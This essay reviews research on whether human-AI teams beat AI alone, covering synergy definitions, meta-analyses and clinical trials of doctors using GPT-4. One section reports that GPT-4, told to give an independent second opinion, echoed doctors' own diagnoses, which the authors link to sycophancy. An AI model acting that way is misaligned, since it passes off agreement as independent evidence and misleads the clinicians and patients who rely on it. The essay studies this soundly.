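# Do humans and AI together outperform AI alone? The evidence, and what the claim assumes about who does the thinking

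## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Human–AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system working on the same problem reach better answers together than either reaches alone. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) connect it with the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people and machines as one system, more effective together than apart. A radiologist, for example, can talk to the patient and read the medical history, while a program that has only the scan may detect variations too faint for the eye. If the two make different mistakes, each might catch some of the other's.

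Some of the most confident versions of the claim come from medicine. In June 2018 the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, adopted its first policy on AI, and its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with a human clinician can advance care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone". That October, *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection* (Stumpe and Mermel, 2018) reported Google's tests of a program that looks for breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Six pathologists using the program were more accurate than either unassisted pathologists or the program alone. In June 2025 the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reported that mixed groups of doctors and AI models had outperformed groups of only doctors or only AI models.

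### Can, usually, should

People use claims like this to mean different things. The weakest version is that there is some task, and some way of sharing it, on which a team beats the AI working alone. A team here is a person and an AI system whose inputs produce one final answer, whoever or whatever makes the final choice. One sound experiment is enough to show this. The Google result supports it, though Stumpe and Mermel caution that the pathologists worked on a simulated task with a single slide per patient.

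Often, though, people mean that human-AI teams usually outperform AI alone, reliably enough to plan around. Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford, told UC Irvine School of Medicine that he had for years restated the "fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics" as "human + computer will outperform either alone". Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, had claimed only that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. Chen's version adds a comparison with the computer alone, and after his own studies of doctors and chatbots he told Stanford Medicine (2025) that the results called for thinking about it "more critically". The belief has spread well beyond medicine. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes it as central to how organisations now deploy AI.

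The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's 2025 announcement, *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, states that combined judgments can outperform either partner, provided two conditions hold. The headline omits both the "can" and the conditions, so it is easy to read as a claim that teams usually do better. Showing that would require a broad sample of tasks, systems and people. The largest attempt, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that teams did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

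Many people want the claim to support a further conclusion, that a human should stay in the loop. "Physicians have to be in the loop," the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). That same week in August, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued the opposite in the medical journal JAMA. According to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates, they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physician-controlled hybrids at five basic cognitive tasks.

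Their argument is about performance, so measurements of performance could refute it. Many arguments for keeping a human involved don't depend on performance. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and to keep final authority over them, before they affect anyone's care. Its main reason is that someone must be accountable for the diagnosis. If teams proved less accurate than AI alone, that argument would still hold, but following it would mean accepting less accurate diagnoses.

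### Three arms

To find out whether a team beats its members, an experimenter needs to measure how well people alone, the AI alone, and the team perform on comparable cases. In the AI-alone arm of the study, no person changes the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues included an experiment in their analysis only if it reported all three measurements.

They write $H$, $AI$ and $HAI$ for the performance of the person, the AI and the team, with higher meaning better. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone:

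$$HAI > H$$

Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the team does better than both:

$$HAI > \max(H, AI)$$

Hemmer and colleagues state the same condition in terms of errors. Give each answer a loss, a number that says how far it falls from the truth (for a yes-or-no question, 0 if right and 1 if wrong), and average the losses over all the cases. The team achieves synergy when

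$$L_{team} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$$

The claim requires humans and AI together to do better than AI alone, so a tie doesn't satisfy it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that doctors with a chatbot had equalled the chatbot alone in one of Chen's studies, and took this to suggest "a synergistic effect". The result doesn't meet the definition of synergy, because the chatbot helped the doctors but adding the doctors produced no measurable improvement over the chatbot alone.

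An invented example shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose a doctor alone is right on 74% of cases, an AI system alone on 90%, and the doctor using the AI on 82%. The losses are then 0.26, 0.10 and 0.18. The AI helps the doctor, who makes nearly a third fewer errors with it, but the two together don't beat the AI alone, because their loss is almost twice the AI's.

The claim holds in some real experiments and not in others. The table compares the invented doctor with three experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss and with a hypothetical set of 25 decisions that Hemmer and colleagues use as an illustration. In that hypothetical set, the person makes 15 errors, the AI 13 and the team 9.

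| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Beats the person? | Beats the AI? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented doctor | 74% | 90% | 82% | Yes | No | No |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No | No |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical 25 decisions | 40% | 48% | 64% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

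With the summaries, human and AI together outperformed AI alone, but the people wrote better summaries before the AI supplied the first draft. A comparison with AI alone would miss this, so "better than either alone" is the better claim to test. Where the AI is better than the human, the two tests are equivalent, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human.

### The missing arm

Without the AI-alone arm of the invented trial, we would know only that doctors score 74% without the AI and 82% with it. That would be synergy if the AI would have scored 78% by itself, but if it would have scored 90%, adding the doctor made the result worse. The trial could not distinguish these two situations, and enrolling ten thousand more doctors would only make the 82% estimate more precise.

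Trials like this are common. Hemmer and colleagues observe that studies showing teams ahead of unaided humans often don't report whether the team also beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same complaint about experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. The few that measured performance tended to report results for the person alone and the team, but not for the AI alone. Such a study can be good evidence of augmentation, but it cannot show that the team beats AI alone, however large the gain.

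Augmentation is sometimes the right thing to measure. Where the law or professional ethics forbids letting a machine decide, AI alone is not an option, and a hospital needs to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. But a trial of that question doesn't test the AI alone, so it is a mistake to cite it as evidence against automation.

The three-arm test applies only to tasks that the person and the AI can each attempt separately. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the pair may be able to do some tasks that one or both of them could not do alone, and their analysis leaves such tasks out.

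### Putting unlike studies on one scale

One experiment counts correct diagnoses, another has judges grade essays, and a third measures how far a price estimate missed. To average these results, researchers convert each one to Hedges' g. They subtract one arm's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an individual score and the average. A slight correction keeps small samples from exaggerating the result.

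If scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team's 82% gives a g of about −0.8 against the AI's 90% and about +0.8 against the doctor's 74%. A negative g means that the team did worse than the comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figure is not a percentage, and it depends on the spread of scores. If scores varied twice as much from person to person, the same eight-point gap would give a g of only 0.4.

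g also doesn't correct for a poor choice of measure. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some medical errors are worse than others. Suppose that in 100 cases the invented AI makes 10 errors, missing 3 cancers and raising 7 false alarms, while the team makes 18, missing 1 cancer and raising 17 false alarms. If a missed cancer counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's total loss is 37 and the team's is 27. The team now beats the AI, and it also beats the doctor alone if the doctor's loss is above 27. A doctor who missed 6 cancers and raised 20 false alarms would have a loss of 80. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be worth including alongside a more accurate AI if that person prevents rare but very harmful errors. Any finding about synergy therefore depends on the measure of loss, and most of the experiments they pooled used overall accuracy or something close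 to it.

### Better than which person?

The doctors' 74% accuracy in the invented trial is an average. Vaccaro and colleagues compare each team with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average in that experiment. That is a sensible rule for pooling results, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ. If the best doctor in the trial scores 93%, she is more accurate than the AI, which scores 90%. A team that includes her and scores 91% beats both the AI and the average doctor, but does worse than she would alone.

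Diagnosticians vary widely in how they compare with AI. According to the Max Planck Society, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Alex Moehring of Purdue University, whose work Wharton Human AI Research describes, studied hundreds of professional radiologists and found that the AI alone beat roughly three quarters of them, while the rest did better than the AI. Which baseline to use depends on the decision. A health service that must staff every night shift has reason to compare the human-AI team with its average diagnostician, while a patient who can choose her specialist should compare it with the best one she can get.

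The result also depends on which AI the team is compared with. If a trial pairs doctors with one model and finds synergy, it shows that the team beat that model, but a newer model working alone may already score higher than the team did. Several judges also tend to do better than one because their errors cancel out, so if five doctors and an AI beat a single AI, they may do so because the group has more members. The Max Planck researchers addressed this by comparing mixed groups with all-human and all-AI groups. But they simulated these groups by combining more than 40,000 separately recorded diagnoses, and the doctors never discussed a case with an AI.

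### Better is not the same as good

Synergy is relative to how well the members do alone, so a team can achieve it and still perform poorly. In the hypothetical 25 decisions, the team passes the test while getting more than a third of its answers wrong, whereas the invented doctor and AI fail it at 82% accuracy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that unskilled people with inaccurate AI systems can qualify just by being "less bad together". Weak members also leave more room for synergy, since an AI that is right 99% of the time leaves its partner only one case in a hundred to improve on.

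Ferrario and colleagues would rather treat a record of synergy as one sign of a reliable process than as a goal in itself. They add that the test is pass or fail and doesn't measure the size of the gain or its cost. The gain can be tiny. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used 1,886 questions that ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception, and its baseline method of merging human and AI judgments gained 0.4 percentage points. That is about seven or eight more right answers, and the human judgments needed to get them cost money.

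The test also requires the correct answers, so it can only score decisions already made. A doctor may know that teams like hers did better than the AI on last year's cases, but she cannot tell from that whether she should overrule the AI on today's patient.

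## What do the pooled experiments show?

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. Only 74 reported results for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together in enough detail to work out how much scores varied. Those papers described 106 experiments. Many included several versions of the AI's advice or more than one measure of performance, so the experiments yielded 370 effect sizes (Hedges' g), one for each comparison.

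On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two partners, person or AI, did alone (g = −0.23). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the shortfall is small but unlikely to be chance. The same teams did well ahead of people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) and further ahead of whichever partner did worse (g = 1.14). The typical team therefore performed better than its weaker member but worse than its stronger one.

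The result doesn't depend on any one paper. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each paper in turn, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. Publication bias also seems unlikely to explain the negative average, since a preference for publishing successes would push it up. The researchers found no sign of such bias in the synergy results, but they did find it in the comparison with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high.

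### Which partner was stronger

The claim usually compares human-AI teams with the AI alone, and on that comparison the average effect is positive (g = 0.30, interval −0.03 to 0.62). Splitting the results by which partner was better alone undermines the mild support this average appears to give the claim.

| Effect sizes from 2020–2023 | Number | Team against the better partner | Team against the person | Team against the AI |
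|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Deciding tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

(Figures that ought to match, such as −0.54 and −0.53, differ slightly because Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a separate model for each column.)

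Teams beat the AI by a very large margin when the person was stronger than the AI, but people working alone already had most of that lead. When the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. These cases make up two thirds of the effect sizes, and they include the ones where someone might seriously consider leaving the job to the AI.

The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers picked. If they had picked equal numbers of tasks from the two groups, the average would be about −0.04, or almost no difference, by a rough calculation from the table. The underlying effects also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. Teams in these experiments usually did worse than their better member, but they sometimes did better. Among the decision tasks that researchers scored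 on accuracy, 44% of the effect sizes showed the team beating both partners.

The fake-review and bird-image results tabulated earlier both come from work by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use to explain the split. Participants saw each case with the AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same across tasks. On the hotel reviews, people alone did barely better than chance, and with the AI's predictions they reached 69%. They would have scored 73% by accepting every prediction, so on balance their own judgment lowered their accuracy by four points. On the bird images, people alone were already more accurate than the AI, at 81%, and its predictions raised their accuracy to 90%.

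Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely spot a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI has misclassified one. This explanation fits both results, but they offer it only as a hypothesis, and judging hotel reviews differs from classifying bird pictures in more than how well people do it.

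### Deciding and creating

The pooled results also differ by type of task. Teams did worse than the better partner on deciding tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). They did slightly better on creating tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, such as a piece of text (g = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). The gain on creating tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

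Vaccaro and colleagues think creating suits teams because it mixes parts that need insight with routine parts. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the detail. But in the creating tasks, teams beat the AI by 1.07 and the person by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI was often the weaker partner. Creating may therefore appear to suit teams partly because the human was stronger than the AI in those tasks. The analysis tested each factor separately, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

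In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. In one of them, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features of it, and the AI then produced the assessment. This was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Across the three experiments, the average effect was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

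### Experiments with generative AI

The 2024 analysis predates most studies of language models because its search window closed seven months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of its experiments used older systems, such as image classifiers and simple statistical models. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the researchers simulated the AI rather than using a working system.

Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023, which gave some reason to expect better results from newer experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues called the rise a potential sign of progress, which may have come from researchers starting to design studies with synergy in mind.

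Their follow-up gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled only experiments on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As of 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), close to the earlier 0.64, but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That shortfall looks larger than the −0.23 of 2024, but the intervals overlap, and the new estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The safest reading is that generative AI has not changed the general pattern.

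The synergy figure is based on much less evidence than the total of 451 experiments suggests. Only 54 of them measured the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers who expect the AI to perform best might be more or less inclined to measure it alone.

AI agents also did nearly all the work of this second analysis. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked another 30. The Claude agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. These checks were small,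 and none compared the pipeline with an independent human review. The match with the manually compiled 2024 result is reassuring, but it can't rule out errors that don't change the average.

Including only peer-reviewed papers also limits the evidence. Experiments take months to run and longer to publish, so few of those included can have used the strongest models of late 2026.

In the follow-up, teams showed more synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also found that generative AI and people working alone performed about equally well on creating tasks, while the AI was clearly better on deciding tasks. If creating tasks once favoured teams because the AI was weak at them, that source of synergy may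 be disappearing.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, blame the poor average on how researchers run their experiments. They went back to the 74 papers and recorded the conditions in each experiment. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice cases, worked through about 30 cases and never learned which answers had been right. Such a participant has almost no way to discover where the AI tends to go wrong. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings rather than routine work.

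Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which told participants the correct answer after each case or, in a few conditions, after a block of cases. (The paper's list of these studies has 11 publications.) Berger and colleagues used Bayesian models to compare average synergy with and without feedback. The models' 95% credible intervals are the ranges in which the true values probably lie.

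Across all the studies, synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, for instance by highlighting the words that had most influenced it. With explanations, synergy averaged −0.31 without feedback (interval −0.48 to −0.11) and 0.30 with it. The second estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true figure could be zero or somewhat negative. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

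Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check them against results. That is plausible, since it is hard to judge an explanation if you never find out whether the answer was right. But none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The comparison is between studies by different researchers on different tasks, so anything else the feedback studies had in common could have produced the gap. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the factors from the 2024 paper added, and the direction of the result held. Those factors include which partner was stronger, but not how close the two were in performance.

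That omission matters because one of the feedback studies, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), found that earlier experiments on AI explanations nearly always used an AI much better than its human partners. In those experiments, explanations moved the team's score closer to the AI's, and the researchers counted that as a success, although the AI alone would have done better. In one of them, people predicting house prices were off by \$331,000 on average, the AI by \$200,000, and the team by \$232,000.

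So Bansal and colleagues built a test in which the team had a fair chance. They measured how well people did unaided, then picked cases on which the AI was about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Participants, recruited online, learned after every case whether they had been right. On the reviews they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by just copying the AI.

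Every human-AI team beat both the people alone and the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% unaided and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Adding explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy. People scored 88% on the beer reviews when the most influential words were highlighted, and explanations written by a person did no better than those generated by software. Explanations also made no measurable difference on the logic questions, where all of them were human-written.

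This happened because, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% on cases the AI got wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

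These experiments are among the few that combined explanations with feedback, so they are part of the evidence behind the positive estimate of 0.30. But all of their participants received feedback, and those who also saw explanations did no better than those who saw only a confidence figure, so the explanations didn't produce the synergy. The feedback, the bonuses or the deliberate matching of accuracy could have produced it, but the design doesn't let us tell which. The study shows convincingly that teams can beat both partners when the partners are about equally good. Because the researchers chose the cases to make this possible, we can't tell from the study how often it happens outside a laboratory.

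The same mechanism may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found, in the 2026 follow-up, that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. If explanations make people accept more of the AI's answers, and the AI is usually the better judge, scores will rise even though nobody has become better at catching its mistakes. Accepting more of its answers would bring the team's score closer to the AI's but not above it.

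Three of the feedback studies followed people from case to case, and Berger and colleagues also looked for learning in three datasets that recorded every trial. Over time, participants came to side with the better-performing AI, but only when the experiment gave them useful signals. Most studies report only an average over the whole session, which would hide improvement towards the end, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than the estimates show. The benefit could also be harder to obtain at work, because late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, as Berger and colleagues note. A doctor, for example, may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

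### Reviews of clinical studies

Medical research shows a similar pattern, though the evidence on language models is weaker. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as one would expect if the AI mostly makes up for what a person lacks.

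Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they committed to a judgment first. Bansal and colleagues had suggested having people think before seeing the AI's answer, hoping they would judge more independently. The two ideas may not conflict. If the AI is the better diagnostician, clinicians who rely on it more will score higher, whereas independence helps mainly when the clinician knows something the AI has missed.

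*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that met its criteria. Only two could be pooled for accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. The pooled estimate was that clinicians using a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, with an interval from 0.08 to 32.74. That interval includes both a severe loss of accuracy and a thirtyfold gain, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Two other studies, which scored diagnosis and management together, showed a gain of about five percentage points. On average, the models saved no time. They improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform it.

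A much larger set of trials has no AI-alone arm. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that those with a language model diagnosed more accurately than those without one (g = 0.20). The 2026 update, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42 studies and 101 effect sizes up to June 2026. The average effect was similar, at 0.22, and the interval narrowed to between 0.18 and 0.27. Most of the trials were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

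The effect is well measured but small. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it amounts to about two points, less than half the average gain over people alone in the 2026 analysis of generative AI. It also measures only augmentation, comparing doctors with a model to doctors without one, so it can't show whether the assisted doctors would have beaten the model alone.

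## Do doctors using language models diagnose better than the models alone?

A few trials also tested the model alone, and one of them started the current dispute about doctors and chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A random half could use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have picked up the answers in training. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

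Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The estimated difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

These scores grade the whole written answer, not just whether the diagnosis was right. For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Doctors who didn't know where an answer came from graded it out of 19. The findings for and against carried 12 of those points and the final diagnosis only 2, so someone who named the wrong disease but argued carefully could still score well. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being right compared with doctors without it, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is consistent with no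 benefit. Some of GPT-4's lead may reflect how thoroughly it writes up a case, which is easier for a chatbot than for a doctor with an hour to finish six.

The result is also imprecise. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit to doctors from using GPT-4, but not a modest one. The AI-alone arm had only 18 answers. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

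Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors gained so little from access to a model that scored 92% because they prompted it badly. The researchers had polished their own prompt, whereas the doctors received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model once or never. Doctors who used one at least monthly gained more, about 5 points, but the interval ran from −7 to 16, so the gain could easily be chance. The trial didn't test this explanation or any other. It is best read now as a historical result about what happened when doctors who were mostly new to chatbots got access to GPT-4 in December 2023.

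### A system designed for two

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem by changing how the doctor and the model worked together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring, and ran their sessions in December 2024 and January 2025. They still used GPT-4, without retraining it, and wrote a long set of instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure.

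They randomly assigned groups of doctors, 70 people in all, to one of two versions of that procedure:

- With the AI as first opinion, the doctor pasted in the case and saw the system's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing an answer.
- With the AI as second opinion, the doctor answered the case using ordinary resources, then pasted in both the case and the answer. The system gave its own analysis, and the doctor kept or revised the original answer.

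In both versions, the system could also write a synthesis. It put the doctor's and the AI's candidate diagnoses in a table, marked where the two agreed, and criticised each suggestion. The doctor could then reply with objections.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answers averaged 82%. The second group's initial answers averaged 75%, which is the baseline for both groups. The gains of 9.9 and 6.8 points were statistically significant, but the 3-point difference between the groups was not. Much of the improvement came from fewer very poor answers.

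For the AI alone, Everett and colleagues report a mean of 87% in the results section, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and 90% in the abstract. The 90% looks like the median rounded up. The abstract compares it with the doctors' means, so the AI appears to lead the first-opinion doctors by 5 points. The difference between the means is 2 points.

The new procedure helped doctors more than plain ChatGPT had a year earlier. Unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone, so Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design rather than a better model. That is reasonable, but the design combined several changes. Every doctor had to paste in the whole case and look at a full answer, while Goh's doctors could ask whatever they liked, or very little. The later group also had more experience with chatbots, and only 6 of the 70 had never used one. No group used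 plain ChatGPT in the later trial, so it's hard to know whether the synthesis mattered or pasting in the full case would have been enough.

### Why a tie is not synergy

According to the abstract, the assisted doctors' accuracy was not statistically different from the AI's. Even a tie would not be synergy, and both groups of doctors scored slightly lower than the AI. Everett and colleagues say that the assisted doctors did not perform better than the AI alone.

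The result also doesn't show that the doctors and the AI were equally good. The AI-alone arm had 30 answers, five for each case, and the researchers had sized the trial to detect a 10-point gap between the two procedures. If adding a doctor lowered scores by 3 or 4 points, a trial of this size would probably miss it, and it could also miss a benefit of that size.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a trial that tested treatment decisions, such as what to do about a lump found by chance in a patient's lung, rather than diagnosis. The best choice can depend on whether the patient is likely to return for a follow-up appointment, so a doctor's experience might matter more than it does in diagnosis. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors worked through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Doctors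 with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The assisted doctors scored an estimated 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with doctors making GPT-4's decisions a good deal worse or a good deal better.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, one of the hospitals involved, announced the result in a press release titled *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025). The result supports that headline as a claim about augmentation, but not about synergy. The release also says that doctors with AI made "safer decisions", but the paper's analysis of potential harm found little or no difference. Graders judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

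The scoring favoured thoroughness here too. Graders gave credit for good suggestions without deducting points for bad ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the doctors' gain from using GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Some real benefit seems to remain, but this scoring is a poor test of whether a doctor improves on the AI, because it gives no credit for removing the AI's bad suggestions, which is one of the most useful things a doctor could do.

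A tie also doesn't show what the doctors contributed. The team would have tied with the AI if every doctor had copied its answers, but also if the doctors had corrected some of its errors and overruled an equal number of its good answers. To distinguish these cases, we'd need to know how often a doctor changed the AI's answer and whether the change helped. Everett and colleagues instead report how the AI changed the doctors' answers. Among the second-opinion doctors, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the system and fell in 12. The AI therefore helped much more often than it hurt, but this doesn't show whether the doctors improved the AI's answers.

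### The AI echoes the doctor

A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it hasn't been swayed by the first, so Everett and colleagues instructed the system to complete its own analysis before considering what the doctor had written. But when the researcher who had run the sessions looked at the transcripts, the doctors' answers seemed to have influenced the supposedly independent analyses.

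To check, the team randomly sampled 29 second-opinion sessions and looked for each doctor's three initial diagnoses in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared in 48% of the sessions. Some overlap is expected, since a doctor and an AI reading the same case will often list the same diseases. So the team made the same comparison with AI lists from 29 first-opinion sessions on the same cases, where the AI had not seen any doctor's answer. All three diagnoses appeared in only 3% of those. The recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often in second-opinion sessions (52%) than in first-opinion sessions (24%).

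The sample is small, it covers only two of the six cases, and the team thought of the analysis after seeing the transcripts. Even so, a jump from 3% to 48% is hard to attribute to chance. Everett and colleagues link the jump to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like.

This is bad for a team, and an average score can hide the problem. Suppose a doctor has settled on the wrong three diseases. An AI that had not seen her answer might have listed the right one, giving her a reason to reconsider. An AI that has seen it repeats her three diseases in its list of five, and she may take the agreement as confirmation even though it adds little evidence. The AI's tendency to repeat a doctor's ideas may also help explain why doctors scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next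 steps when the AI went first. But seeing the AI's answer first could equally have made them more inclined to copy it.

The model's tendency to echo the doctor looks fixable. It received the case and the doctor's answer in the same message, and instructing a model to ignore part of a message is unreliable. Software could give the model the case alone, save its answer, and then show it the doctor's. The system also had simpler faults, such as failing to show the synthesis at all in 10% of second-opinion cases. The trial therefore did not test the best possible team, even with GPT-4.

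### Trained doctors and planted errors

If poor prompting was the problem in 2023, training should help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial, run from December 2024 to May 2025, that was completed by 58 doctors in Pakistan who had all trained in using language models. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, a far larger gain than in any of the American trials. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it (interval 5.5 to 17.5).

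Both groups had the training, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from it. The low unaided score may matter more, because it left a lot of room for improvement. The same pattern is stronger among medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model chose the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did. It seems likely that these students mostly repeated the model's answer for that disease.

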